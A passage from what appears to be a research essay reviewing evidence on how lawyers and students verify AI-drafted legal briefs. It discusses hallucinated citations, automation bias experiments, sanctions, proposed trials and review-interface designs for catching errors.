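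For students who check only some answers, the tool's stated confidence is a poor guide to which ones to check. John and colleagues gave three AI systems 60 problems in Indian contract law and asked each to rate its confidence from 1 to 10. Meta AI got 19 wrong and rated its confidence at 9 or higher on all of them. ChatGPT got seven wrong and rated its confidence that high on four. A student who looked up only the answers rated below 9 would have caught none of Meta AI's errors. The prompt may have inflated these ratings, because it told the systems to answer like a senior judge and give a definitive verdict.

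Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reimagining Legal Fact Verification with GenAI*, interviewed 18 lawyers who work on deals, contracts and compliance rather than litigation. Much of their checking concerns facts such as who owns a company's shares. The researchers recruited the lawyers through personal contacts, and 13 of the 18 had two years' experience or less.

Several participants had encountered false legal references that looked unusually credible. One lawyer described tracing Gen AI's interpretation of a regulation back to the official text to check it. Participants said such tracing could take longer than doing the verification by hand, which would cancel out the time the AI had saved. They still found AI useful for other work, such as first drafts and lists of search terms. One said it identified contract risks he might have overlooked in a single review, so AI may prevent some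 omission errors as well as cause them.

These lawyers described much more thorough checking than the students did. This doesn't establish that experience makes people more careful, because the two groups did different work in different settings, and lawyers talking to a researcher have good reason to describe the procedure they are supposed to follow. Han and colleagues did not watch anyone work. Even sworn accounts of checking can be doubted, as when the judge in *Flycatcher* disbelieved one.

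### The missing measurement

Nobody appears to know what share of the errors in an AI draft a practicing lawyer catches. Williams identified this gap in existing studies of legal AI, and the trials and surveys above don't provide the figure either. He notes that the New York State Bar Association has acknowledged a lack of independent studies and benchmarks.

Firms can't easily fill the gap with their own records. New York's bar association recommends that legal aid organizations track the percentage of AI outputs that reviewers accept on first review, but Williams points out that a high percentage could mean either that the tool is reliable or that the reviewer is lenient.

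Researchers have already done some of the work a better study would require. Liu and colleagues have planted errors in real briefs, Harasta and colleagues have recruited practicing lawyers, and Nielsen and colleagues have built software that records how people read.

A study that combined these pieces should use lawyers, because students may not be a good substitute. Nielsen and colleagues cite two experiments in which law students and judges behaved differently. They think the difference may matter less for finding facts in a document than for deciding a case. If so, students would be a better substitute in research on quotations and page numbers than in research on misstated holdings.

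### A trial that would settle it

Researchers could give practicing litigators access to a legal database and a brief with 40 citations and some planted errors, and ask them to get the brief ready to file. The instructions should not mention the errors, since lawyers who expect to find some will look harder than usual. Afterwards, the researchers would explain the deception and count the errors each lawyer had caught.

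The planted errors should cover all five kinds in Liu and colleagues' taxonomy, because a lawyer might catch every nonexistent case and miss every altered quotation. Half the lawyers would get a brief with two errors and the other half a brief with twenty, to test for the prevalence effect. Every brief would also omit one controlling decision, and the researchers would score that omission separately. The researchers would also need to count the correct citations that lawyers removed, or a lawyer who deleted everything would get a perfect score.

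To test automation bias, the researchers would tell half of each group that an AI system wrote the brief and the other half that an associate did. Because the text and errors would be identical, any difference in the share of errors caught would come from what the lawyers believed about the author. Another group should review a brief that an associate actually wrote, with the original mistakes left in, because people probably make different errors from machines. A firm choosing between the two kinds of draft needs to know how many errors remain in each after review.

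The software should record when each lawyer opened a source, how long it stayed open and which part was on screen. Nielsen and colleagues already did much of this, recording which lines of the complaint were visible each second and the time of every click. Researchers could use these logs to separate failures that look identical in a sanctions order.

| What the logs show | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
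| She never opened the source | She trusted the draft, ran out of time or didn't care |
| She opened it but never reached the cited page | She confirmed only that the case exists |
| The relevant passage was on her screen, but she missed the error | She didn't compare the texts closely, or misjudged the holding |
| She opened fewer sources, or missed more errors, later in the brief | Verification fatigue |

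The last row works only if the researchers place the errors at random. Otherwise, lawyers might miss more errors near the end because the harder ones were there. Even with random placement, a log records what was on the screen, not what the lawyer read, so the explanations would still be inferences.

The trial would need about 410 lawyers to distinguish a group that catches 80% of a certain kind of error from one that catches 60%. By the usual statistical standards (5% significance and 80% power), each group needs about 82 chances to catch that kind of error. Each lawyer in the low-error group sees only two of the five kinds, because the brief has two errors of different kinds. That group would therefore need about 205 lawyers, and the high-error group would have the same number.

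At five minutes per citation, each review would take three hours and 20 minutes, and all 410 would take nearly 1,400 hours. At an assumed rate of $300 an hour, the lawyers' time would cost about $410,000. Nielsen and colleagues paid their students $20 each, about $4,100 in total, which may help explain why researchers so often study students.

A smaller trial could still answer the main question of whether the prevalence effect holds for lawyers, but it would not show which kinds of error they miss. If the researchers combined all kinds of error, 82 lawyers in each group would be enough, even if every lawyer who missed one error in the shorter list also missed the other. That would cost about $164,000 at the same rate.

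Volunteers who know researchers are recording them will probably check drafts more carefully than they would before an ordinary deadline. The trial could give some of them a time limit, but it couldn't reproduce a real client, a judge or a partner waiting for the draft, so they would probably catch somewhat more errors than they would at work.

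## Do warnings, feedback and the threat of sanctions make people check?

So far, the evidence about what makes people check an AI system's work comes mostly from students and paid online participants. Researchers have warned them, trained them, paid them, and told them they would have to answer for their decisions. Several of these measures helped, but none got everyone to check.

### Warnings

Researchers at Boston University told students that ChatGPT often summarizes academic sources inaccurately and struggles with complex mathematics, then had them use it for both tasks. According to Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them*, the warning made students significantly more likely to verify the summaries. It had no significant effect on whether they checked the mathematics, which they rarely did. Some said they already trusted AI's mathematical ability,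 and some said they checked less because of the time limit.

Most lawyers have heard that AI invents cases, but if warnings work only for some tasks, that warning may be too narrow. A lawyer who takes it seriously will search for each case name but may not check the quotations against the opinions.

Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, tested a more general warning on high school seniors. Some read a text about how ChatGPT works, what its limits are and how to use it properly. All of them then solved math puzzles with ChatGPT's recommendations, half of which were wrong. They adopted 52.1% of the wrong ones. The text did not significantly reduce that share, but it did lead students to ignore more of the correct recommendations.

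Armin Alimardani, a law lecturer at the University of Wollongong in Australia, went further and ran practical sessions for his students on verifying AI output. He writes in LSJ, a magazine for lawyers in New South Wales, that he also encouraged them to use AI for an assignment on autonomous vehicles. Of the 72 students, 28 let him study their work. Few had cited invented sources, but several had attributed false or inaccurate claims to real ones. One wrote that autonomous vehicles could remove up to nine out of ten cars in urban areas. In the source, that figure applied to shared "TaxiBots" combined with high-capacity public transport in a mid-sized European city.

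Alimardani's explanation is "verification drift", in which people start out cautious, then come to trust the polished output and check it less. But he did not measure the students' trust as they worked. He also describes no untrained group for comparison, so the training may have prevented many errors without the study showing it. He says he overlooked several of the inaccuracies himself until he spent hours on each assignment checking every claim against its source, so some students may have checked and missed them too.

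Skitka, Mosier and colleagues reported in *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000) that teaching people about automation bias reduced commission errors in a flight simulator experiment, but not omission errors. A lawyer with similar training might reject more false citations but still overlook a missing case.

A warning may also need to tell people what to do about the risk. In *Examining University Students' Artificial Intelligence-Generated Content (AIGC) Verification Intention* (2026), a survey of 432 students, willingness to verify depended on both recognizing the risk and feeling able to deal with it. But the survey measured intentions rather than behavior, and many lawyers who cited fake cases in filings presumably intended to check them.

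### Pay and feedback

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI system's answer with minimal scrutiny. They present it as broader than automation bias, but they mostly measured how often people followed a wrong answer, which is a commission error.

In their first experiment, 359 people at a university laboratory solved seven short puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. About two thirds of them could consult a chatbot built on GPT-4o. The researchers had secretly instructed it to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others. People without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with it solved 71.0% when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. People who consulted it when it was wrong followed its answer about four times out of five.

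The third experiment, with 450 people recruited online, tested whether pay and feedback would help. One group earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and found out immediately whether each answer was right. The other group got neither. Everyone also solved one puzzle without the chatbot.

| | No pay or feedback | Pay and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected wrong advice after consulting the chatbot | 20.0% | 42.3% |
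| Followed correct advice after consulting the chatbot | 87.6% | 92.2% |
| Solved the puzzle when the chatbot was set to be wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |
| Solved the puzzle without the chatbot | 42.4% | 64.2% |

This is a better result than Puppart and Aru's, because people rejected more bad advice and accepted more good advice. Even so, the paid group followed wrong advice 58% of the time. Pay and feedback made people better at solving puzzles on their own (last two rows), but wrong chatbot advice still put them about 19 points below that level, compared with about 12 points in the unpaid group. The extra effort does not seem to have made the chatbot's mistakes less damaging.

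Shaw told Scientific American that both pay and feedback reduced deference to faulty AI. The experiment tested them only together, so it can't show how much effect either had alone. That matters for lawyers, who have a lot at stake but seldom learn that a citation was false unless someone challenges it.

Better feedback might not help lawyers much either. The chatbot was wrong about half the time, so a person who consulted it on all six available puzzles would almost certainly have seen it make a mistake. But a lawyer who received perfect feedback on six citations would have only about a 33% chance of seeing a false one at the rate Liu and colleagues measured for GPT-5.1, and about a 7% chance at the mid-2024 rate. Otherwise, she would learn only that all six were correct.

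### Accountability

A judge can ask a lawyer to explain anything she has signed. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) tested this kind of pressure in *Accountability and Automation Bias*, again with students in simulated flights. The students made fewer errors of both kinds when the researchers held them accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions.

*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, by Shah and Bliss (2017), describes a smaller experiment in which 52 students identified targets in simulated combat. Students whose automated aid was right 60% of the time made more errors than those whose aid was right 80% of the time, but holding students accountable eliminated the difference.

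The result was weaker for professionals. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues put airline pilots through simulated flights and found that making them accountable had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable did double-check the automation more, but the researchers found this only when they went back over the data. Feeling accountable may have made these pilots check more, or pilots who were already careful may have been more likely to feel accountable.

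Lawyers are probably more like the pilots than the students. Pilots are already accountable for their flying, so an experimenter's reminder adds little. Lawyers are also already accountable, because they certify their filings under Rule 11. Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, notes that in earlier experiments the researcher acted as an authority figure and stayed in the room. Nobody knew how long the effect of accountability would last after the authority figure left. A lawyer checking citations the night before a deadline usually has no judge or partner present.

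### Attitudes to AI

People who like AI may be less inclined to question it. In a study published in February 2026 by Sophie Nightingale of Lancaster University and her colleagues, participants classified images with guidance that was right only half the time. The researchers told some of them that the guidance came from people and others that it came from AI. In the AI group, participants with positive attitudes to AI did worse than those with less favorable views, Scientific American reports. Attitudes to AI made no such difference among those told that the guidance came from people.

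Shaw and Nave found a similar pattern. In their first experiment, participants whose trust was one standard deviation higher had about 3.5 times the odds of following wrong advice. However, trust was measured after the puzzles, so relying on the chatbot may have led people to report more trust.

Neither study shows that changing a lawyer's attitude would change how she checks. In Skitka's earlier experiment, students underestimated their aid's reliability and still followed most of its wrong instructions. A firm might catch more errors by assigning its AI skeptics to review drafts, but it would still have to make sure they opened the sources.

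### Deadlines, billing and a good record

The pressures of the job can discourage lawyers from checking even when they know it is their duty. Deadlines are the most obvious pressure, and Liu and colleagues note that lawyers in several cases, including *Kaur v. Desso* and *Lexos Media v. Overstock*, have cited lack of time.

In their second experiment, Shaw and Nave tested time pressure by giving some of the 485 participants only 30 seconds per puzzle. Without the chatbot, the limit cut correct answers from 46.9% to 32.6%. But it did not make people noticeably more likely to follow wrong advice. They followed it 72.3% of the time with the limit and 74.6% without it. The limit mainly hurt their ability to find the right answer themselves. Across all three experiments, people who consulted a faulty chatbot rejected its advice and solved the puzzle 19.7% of the time, but only 6.2% of the time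 under the 30-second limit. Part of that drop may come from people who ran out of time, which counted as a wrong answer.

If lawyers behave similarly, a hurried lawyer may notice a bad citation but replace it with another bad one. The lawyers in *Lacey* did something like this when they corrected a quotation but left the wrong page number.

There is much less evidence on billing. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, a Tech Policy Press commentary by a researcher on automated work, argues that scarce time and productivity targets turn careful scrutiny into routine acceptance. In a law firm, the effect may depend on how the firm charges. Under a fixed fee, time spent checking reduces the firm's profit. Under an hourly fee, the client pays for that time, which should encourage checking, but a client who expected AI to lower the bill may object. Alimardani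 suspects that for some tasks, using AI and then checking everything takes longer than ordinary legal research. A firm that adopted AI to save time may respond by shortening the check.

A long run of correct citations also makes checking seem less worthwhile. Suppose a lawyer thinks her tool is equally likely to have GPT-5.1's false-citation rate of 6.57% or the mid-2024 rate of 1.23%. Before checking anything, she should expect 3.9% of its citations to be false. If she then checks 40 and they are all correct, the lower rate becomes much more likely, and her estimate should fall to about 1.7%. She has good reason to worry less about the next citation. But a judge would sanction her for the brief as a whole, and the chance that her next 40-citation brief contains at least one false citation is still about 44%.

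### Do sanctions deter?

In April 2026, the Alabama Supreme Court sanctioned an attorney for briefs full of inaccurate AI citations, many of them to cases that did not exist. According to Scientific American, he had already learned that one filing cited a made-up precedent and had promised it wouldn't happen again. One justice noted in a concurring opinion that the attorney then cited "nonexistent cases at the end of the very next sentence." The same week, at least one other lawyer received sanctions for continuing to file hallucinated material after a warning.

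The warning to the Alabama attorney was unusually pointed, because it concerned his own filing and he had just acknowledged it in writing. He probably didn't look up the new cases, since a search would have exposed them. But he made the promise before the court sanctioned him, so his case shows that a warning and a threat failed, not whether a penalty would have. News coverage also rarely includes lawyers who get such a warning and then check every citation.

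In *Mid Central v. HoosierVac*, a federal court in Indiana said in 2025 that "lesser sanctions have been insufficient to deter the conduct," and Liu and colleagues report that courts have been increasing their penalties. Fines have not stopped the filings, but judges can't see how many more there would have been without fines.

A fine alone gives a lawyer little reason to check. Checking 40 citations costs $1,000, at five minutes each and an assumed $300 an hour. At the mid-2024 rate, 39% of unchecked briefs would contain a false citation. If courts caught every such brief and imposed the $2,500 fine from *Fletcher*, the average fine per unchecked brief would be about $975. If they caught one in ten, it would be under $100, and a lawyer who thought only about money would check only if getting caught meant a total loss of more than about $26,000. Many lawyers would put the loss higher, because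 a sanctions order can bring bad publicity, drive away clients and perhaps end in the loss of their license. The calculation also ignores the harm to the client, which a conscientious lawyer would count.

Research on crime suggests that raising the chance of detection could matter as much as raising the fine. In *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century*, Nagin (2013) found much more consistent evidence for a deterrent effect from the certainty of being caught than from the severity of punishment. Nobody seems to have tested this on lawyers' citations, but a court could do so by checking every citation in a random sample of filings.

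### What the trend can show

Damien Charlotin's database listed more than 1,400 cases by about May 2026. Charlotin told Scientific American that the list had seemed to be growing exponentially as recently as the previous fall, but that additions had leveled off at around 350 to 400 decisions a quarter. He said this plateau had lasted two or three months, which is one quarter at most and too short to show that sanctions are working.

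Liu and colleagues say that filings with hallucinated citations are growing steadily, but their chart shows a cumulative count, which rises even when the number of new filings each quarter is flat. At a constant 375 decisions a quarter, Charlotin's total would rise by 1,500 in a year, more than it rose in the previous three years.

The number of decisions could also level off even if the way lawyers check has changed. The invented figures below show how different situations can produce the same count.

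| Situation | AI-assisted filings per quarter | Share with false authorities | Share of those that lead to a decision | Decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 50,000 | 1.5% | 50% | 375 |
| AI use doubles and people check better | 100,000 | 0.75% | 50% | 375 |
| AI use doubles and courts write about fewer cases | 100,000 | 1.5% | 25% | 375 |
| AI use quadruples and people check better | 200,000 | 0.75% | 50% | 750 |

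The count is the same in the second and third rows, although sanctions may be working in the second and are not working in the third. In the last row, the count doubles even though the share of bad filings has halved. If AI use is rising, a real plateau would mean that something has improved or that courts are recording less. The improvement could come from better models or citation-checking software as easily as from fear of a fine.

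Decisions also come months after the filings they concern, about eight months for the *Flycatcher* default judgment. Even if that judgment led every lawyer in New York to start checking AI drafts, the database might not reflect the change for several months.

A better test would separately track lawyers and people who represent themselves. Both groups can use the same AI systems, but only lawyers risk professional discipline. If the share of bad filings fell among lawyers after a well-publicized sanction and stayed the same in the other group, that would be decent evidence of deterrence. Researchers would still need to know how many filings each group had prepared with AI.

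### Is it just neglect?

Some readers of these cases will see psychological explanations as excuses for laziness. They will say that the lawyers knew they had to read their authorities and didn't, and that courts should punish them until they do. The court record considerably supports this view. Lee in *Park v. Kim*, Feldman in *Flycatcher* and Hersh in *Fletcher* all filed briefs without properly checking the citations. *Prince Global* is the only prominent case in which a full check may have been done and failed. But neglect is probably overrepresented in the record, because it lets through citations to nonexistent cases, which are easier to detect than a changed word.

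People can follow a machine's mistakes even when they care about getting the right answer, which suggests that neglect isn't the whole explanation. In a simulated drone-warfare experiment by Alan Wagner, Colin Holbrook and colleagues, participants decided whether images showed civilians or enemy combatants, and whether to fire. A robot then gave them random feedback. Their first judgments were mostly accurate, but they reversed them in most cases where the robot disagreed. Holbrook told Scientific American that the participants "were really trying." Unlike lawyers, however, they had no source to consult.

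Shaw and Nave's results are a fairer test, and they partly support the neglect view. Small payments and immediate feedback more than doubled the rate at which people rejected wrong advice. Many of those who followed it could therefore have done better. A lawyer who could lose her license should have a stronger motive to check than a 20-cent payment gives. But even when people were paid and had just seen the chatbot fail, they still followed most of the wrong advice.

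Sanctions are therefore a reasonable remedy for lawyers who never open the sources, especially if courts catch them more often. They are much less effective when a lawyer opens the right case but misses one changed word, as in the *Fox* quotation, because she already believes she has done her duty and a larger fine would not help her find the error.

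## Which changes to the reviewer's task catch more errors?

A bigger fine does nothing for a lawyer who opened the right opinion and overlooked one word, but a different way of reviewing might. Suppose she is checking an AI draft that contains this paragraph about attorney's fees:

> Defendants may recover only those fees "that they would not have incurred but for the frivolous claim." *Fox v. Vice*, 563 U.S. 826 (2011). They must prove which hours their lawyers spent on that claim. *Chambers v. NASCO, Inc.*, 501 U.S. 32 (1991). New York courts apply the same rule. *Matter of Bourguignon v. Coordinated Behavioral Health Servs., Inc.*, 114 A.D.3d 947 (2014).

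*Bourguignon* does not exist. *Fox* exists and supports the sentence, but the Supreme Court wrote "he would not have paid," not "they would not have incurred." *Chambers* is real but off point, since it concerns a court's power to make a party pay for bad-faith conduct and upheld an award of the other side's full fees. Suppose also that the court hearing the motion has its own binding decision on how to divide the hours, which the draft omits.

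### Opening every source

Forced source-opening is a review rule or interface that blocks approval of a citation until the reviewer has opened the cited source. It should help with lawyers who never look, like Heather Hersh in *Fletcher*, and with those who assume that a colleague has looked, like the associate in *Lacey*. A stricter version also makes the reviewer record the supporting passage:

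1. She opens the opinion in a legal database, not in a copy that the drafting tool supplies.
2. She turns to the cited page and copies the passage that supports the draft's sentence into a log.
3. If the draft quotes the case, the software compares the quotation with the copied passage and marks every word that differs.
4. She writes a few words about what the passage decides, and the software then lets her approve the citation.

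Trying to open the sources would be enough to catch the *Bourguignon* citation, because no such opinion exists. She would catch the other two errors only by keeping the log. The software would mark "incurred" in the *Fox* quotation, and she would search *Chambers* for a passage about dividing hours and find none.

Nobody seems to have tested this rule on lawyers. There is better evidence that people seldom open sources when they have a choice. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which 308 people answered factual questions with help from an AI system. When the system's answers included links to sources, people clicked on at least one link in only 22% to 28% of tasks. The figure should be higher for lawyers because, unlike these participants, they have a duty to check sources.

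Reviewers who open a source may not read it closely enough to catch errors in the draft. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, asked 162 paid online participants to check facts that an AI system had extracted from three articles about wildlife conservation. The researchers had replaced about 30% of the facts with plausible falsehoods. One group of 54 people checked the facts against the full articles, and the researchers excluded responses on any article a participant never opened. Even so, judging by its scores, the group caught only about 74% of the falsehoods. The articles were short and written for the general public. Court opinions are harder to read, although lawyers also have more training and more at stake.

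At five minutes per citation, opening 40 sources takes three hours and 20 minutes. If logging adds two minutes per citation, the review takes an hour and 20 minutes longer, which costs $400 at an assumed $300 an hour. The log saves some of that time later, because anyone who picks up the brief can see which citations a colleague has checked. In *Lacey*, a log would have shown the other lawyers that nobody had opened *Booth*. After interviewing lawyers about fact verification, Han and colleagues recommended AI systems that others can audit, and a log of this kind would give an auditor a record to examine.

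A tired reviewer can get around the basic rule by opening 40 tabs and closing them. A minimum viewing time would only encourage her to leave each tab open while she answers email. Judge Wingate's requirement that his staff print every cited case has the same weakness, because a clerk can print a case without reading it. The log is harder to fake, but she can search for a likely phrase and copy the text around it, or ask an AI system to pick the passage. She might also copy from the syllabus of a Supreme Court case, which is not part of the opinion.

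### Putting the source beside the claim

An interface can show the source next to the draft so that a lawyer doesn't have to compare a quotation from memory. When she clicks on a sentence, the software finds the most similar passages in the cited opinion and displays them in a side panel. She can open the rest of the opinion with one more click.

*Using a Human-AI Teaming Approach to Create and Curate Scientific Datasets* (2026) describes SCILIRE, a tool for scientists that works much like this. It shows how closely each AI-generated entry matches the source document, retrieves the three most relevant paragraphs and bolds the matching words. A version for lawyers should probably highlight the words that don't match instead. In the *Fox* quotation, bold type would draw her eye to "but for the frivolous claim," which the draft got right, and the high similarity score would reassure her.

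Irons and colleagues tested a similar design on their other two groups. One group saw the three paragraphs that a search program rated most relevant, without the rest of the article. The other saw an explanation from an AI model that the researchers had prompted to justify the answer.

| | Full article | Three retrieved paragraphs | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time for a correct judgment | 45.8 seconds | 33.0 seconds | 25.4 seconds |
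| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Judgments that were right | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| False answers caught (estimate) | 74% | 81% | 41% |

The last row is calculated from the two above it. When 30% of answers are false, the share of false answers accepted is (share accepted − share of correct judgments + 0.30) ÷ 0.60. Irons and colleagues also analyzed the false answers separately and found that people with the AI explanation did significantly worse on them than either other group.

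People given the retrieved paragraphs caught about as many false answers as people with the full article, or slightly more, and took 28% less time. By the same calculation, they also rejected more of the correct answers, about 16% against 9%. The explanation group did worse than its overall score suggests, because people who accept nearly everything will usually be right if most answers are true. If 2% of the citations in a draft are false, a lawyer who approves every citation will be right 98% of the time.

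A reviewer can check a quotation or a pincite against a short passage in the side panel, but to check a holding she needs the full opinion, because a holding often depends on facts and qualifications from different parts of it. When an answer was a list or a summary, people with the full article were somewhat more accurate than people with the paragraphs, though the difference was not statistically significant. If the software searched *Chambers* for language about attorney's fees, it would find many passages, and a hurried reviewer might take them as support.

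Nielsen, Swoopes and Glassman propose related designs for judges in *Law is vulnerable to AI influence; interface design can help*. They call an interface "AI-resilient" if it helps people notice an AI system's mistakes and recover from them. One design shows a long legal document in full and highlights the important parts, so the reader doesn't have to depend on a summary. Another shows several AI responses to a request for citations side by side and highlights where they overlap. A lawyer might notice that *Bourguignon* was invented if it appeared in only one response, but a model can repeat an invented case, so the lawyer would still have to look it up.

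Their essay argues for these designs but doesn't test them. The closest test in law is Nielsen's earlier trial of AI highlighting with law students, but all the AI output in that trial was sound, so it can't show whether highlighting helps readers notice mistakes.

The main difficulty is access to the opinions, because the software needs a database that includes page numbers and free copies often lack them. Reviewers can also unintentionally defeat the design by reading only the panel and never opening the opinion. They will then miss anything the search program failed to retrieve, such as a sentence two pages later that limits the holding.

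### Why a source may help more than an explanation

An AI system can easily add a sentence to each citation explaining why the case supports the point, but this may not help lawyers catch more errors. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that people weigh the effort of checking a machine against the benefit of getting the answer right. On this view, an explanation reduces blind acceptance only if it makes checking much easier.

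In experiments with mazes, a simulated AI system told people which of four exits was the right one, and it was correct 80% of the time. Some people also saw its route drawn on the maze. The drawn route made no clear difference on small and medium mazes, but on the largest ones, which were hard to solve alone, people who could see it followed fewer wrong answers. A route written in words ("left, up, right") was harder to use, and people who had it followed more wrong answers than those with the drawn route, and about as many as people with no explanation. Raising the bonus for a correct answer from one cent to 50 cents also reduced the number of wrong answers people followed.

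In a further test, the drawn route turned blue wherever it went through a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw it followed a wrong answer. This result is encouraging but has little practical use, because a drafting tool that could reliably mark its own false citations could also remove them.

The drawn route was easy to check because it lay on top of the maze. A sentence explaining why *Chambers* supports the draft is more like the written directions, because the lawyer must still open *Chambers* to check it. A passage from the opinion is closer to the drawn route. This is an inference from the results of Vasconcelos and colleagues, who did not test access to sources.

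Newer experiments with generative AI support it. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, people agreed with 78.2% of wrong answers when the answers came alone. The figure rose to 82.8% with an explanation and fell to 68.2% with links to sources. With both, it was 76.9%, so the explanation seems to have cancelled most of the benefit of the links. Links also made people more willing to accept correct answers. But 68.2% is still very high, though the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Some participants also said that the mere presence of links made an answer more credible.

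Confidence labels seem less promising than either. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, showed 5,151 people chatbot answers with various indicators of confidence, sources or neither. The indicators had small effects on how people perceived the chatbot, and these effects disappeared once people learned whether the answer was correct. The experiment did not measure whether people caught errors. In separate interviews, one person took a high-confidence label to mean that the system had already double-checked its answer, so she wouldn't need to. A lawyer who read a label that way would check less.

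### Making the reviewer think first

Cognitive forcing is a design that makes a person think or act before accepting a machine's answer. It might help a lawyer who has the source open but relies on the draft's account of it. For *Chambers*, the software could hide the draft's sentence, show her the opinion and ask what the court decided about attorney's fees. After she wrote an answer, the software would reveal the sentence, and she would probably notice that it had little in common with her answer. The same question would not help with the *Fox* quotation, because she would describe the rule correctly and find that the draft matched her description.

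The best-known evidence comes from Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*. They showed 199 online participants photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting, low-carbohydrate one. A simulated AI system listed the ingredients it had recognized, suggested replacements, and explained them with figures for carbohydrates and flavor. It identified the right ingredient to remove 75% of the time.

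Some participants saw the suggestion and explanation immediately and, in some cases, the system's confidence when it was unsure. Others used one of three forcing designs: they had to click a button to see the suggestion, make their own choice before seeing it, or wait 30 seconds for it to appear. A final group had no AI help.

| | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the right ingredient to remove, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
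| Picked the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's choice when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

When the AI was wrong, people with a forcing design found the right ingredient more than three times as often as people who only had an explanation, but much less often than people who had no AI. The success rate on the complete task, which also required the best replacement, was 3% with an explanation, 9% with a forcing design and 18% with no AI. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another.

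Forcing did not improve overall performance. Judging from the averages, when the AI was right, about 67% of people with forcing picked the correct ingredient, compared with 72% of those without it. This small difference may be chance, but it fits the idea that people who resist bad advice also resist some good advice. A law firm might accept that, because a false citation in a filing does more harm than a few extra minutes spent on a true one.

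Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex than the simple explanations, and when the AI was wrong they tended to do best with the designs they liked and trusted least. Buçinca and colleagues also divided participants by how much they enjoy effortful thinking. With the forcing designs, both groups became better at spotting the right ingredient when the AI was wrong, but only the group that enjoys such thinking more improved significantly on the complete task. That group also liked and trusted the forcing designs less than the simple explanations, so a firm may hear the most complaints from the lawyers who benefit most.

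A newer experiment more closely resembles reviewing a draft, but its results are weaker. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, gave 214 people five writing tasks, each with an AI-generated plan and draft. Three of the five contained planted errors. Before judging the draft, some people answered questions about the plan's assumptions, some considered what would happen if a step changed, some did both, and some did neither.

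People who were asked about assumptions accepted faulty drafts significantly less often than people who were asked the "what if" questions, and according to the abstract, the assumptions questions were the most effective way to reduce overreliance. But no group did significantly better than the people who answered no questions. In an analysis that adjusted for differences between participants, the assumptions group even had lower odds of judging a draft correctly than the group without questions. Adding a few reflective questions to a firm's review form probably won't help reviewers catch many more errors.

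Forcing is also easy to evade. A lawyer can type "supports the point" in the box for every case, click the button immediately, or look at her phone during the 30-second delay. Questions work better if careless answers are easy to spot. For example, "What did the court decide about dividing the hours?" is harder to answer without reading the case than "Have you considered whether this case is on point?"

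### Writing a list before reading the draft

None of these designs would reveal the binding decision that the draft left out. To find it, a reviewer has to think about the problem before the draft gives her its version:

1. She reads the client's facts and the other side's papers, but not the draft.
2. She lists the issues and, after a short search, the controlling authorities she expects to see on each.
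3. She saves the list, and the software then gives her the draft.
4. She accounts for every difference. An authority on her list but not in the draft may be an omission, and an authority in the draft but not on her list deserves a closer look.

In the example, a search for decisions of that court on dividing fees should put the missing case on her list. *Chambers* might also look odd to her, because she would not have expected a case about bad-faith conduct. The list would not help her check the *Fox* quotation.

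Buçinca and colleagues' experiment is relevant here despite its subject, because the simulated AI's mistakes were omissions. The AI failed to recognize the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and left it off its list. About half of the people without AI found that ingredient in the photograph, compared with only 8% of those who immediately saw the AI's incomplete list and its explanation. The figure was 27% across the three forcing groups, one of which had to choose before seeing the list. Buçinca and colleagues also cite Green and Chen, who found that people made better decisions if they saw a machine's recommendation only after deciding for themselves.

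Those participants could see the whole meal, but a lawyer has to search for a missing case or remember it. The Minnesota trial with Gemini can't settle the question either. Starting with AI did no harm in that trial, but the students had every source they needed in a packet.

Making the list takes as long as the research behind it, so a lawyer who researched every issue thoroughly would lose most of the time that the AI draft had saved. A reasonable compromise is to search only for controlling authority on the two or three issues that could decide the motion. A beginner may also not know enough to write a useful list, so someone who knows the field should write it.

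The obvious way to get around this design is to skim the draft before writing the list. A lawyer can also ask an AI system for the list, which may well leave out the same case that the draft omits. Or she can write headings so general ("entitlement to fees, amount of fees") that any draft would satisfy them. The software can require at least one named authority for each issue, but it can't detect whether she thought of it herself.

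### One kind of error at a time

A reviewer who runs all six checks on each citation keeps switching between tasks. As she tires, she may drop the slower checks, or grow used to catching the common errors and miss the rare ones. She could instead go through the whole brief three times. On the first pass, she confirms that every case exists under the name and number given. On the second, she compares every quotation with its source and checks the pincites. On the third, she reads each opinion to see whether it supports the proposition and is still good law. The first pass would catch *Bourguignon*, the second *Fox*, and the third *Chambers*.

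Research on airport screening gives some support to this division. Menneer and colleagues (2007), in *Costs in searching for two targets*, found that people searching X-ray images for two kinds of threat at once were less accurate than people searching for one, and suggested that screeners might specialize. The finding that people miss the rarer of two targets also favors separate passes, because a reviewer could look for altered quotations without also looking for the more common wrong page numbers. Both results come from image searches, so they may not apply to legal drafts.

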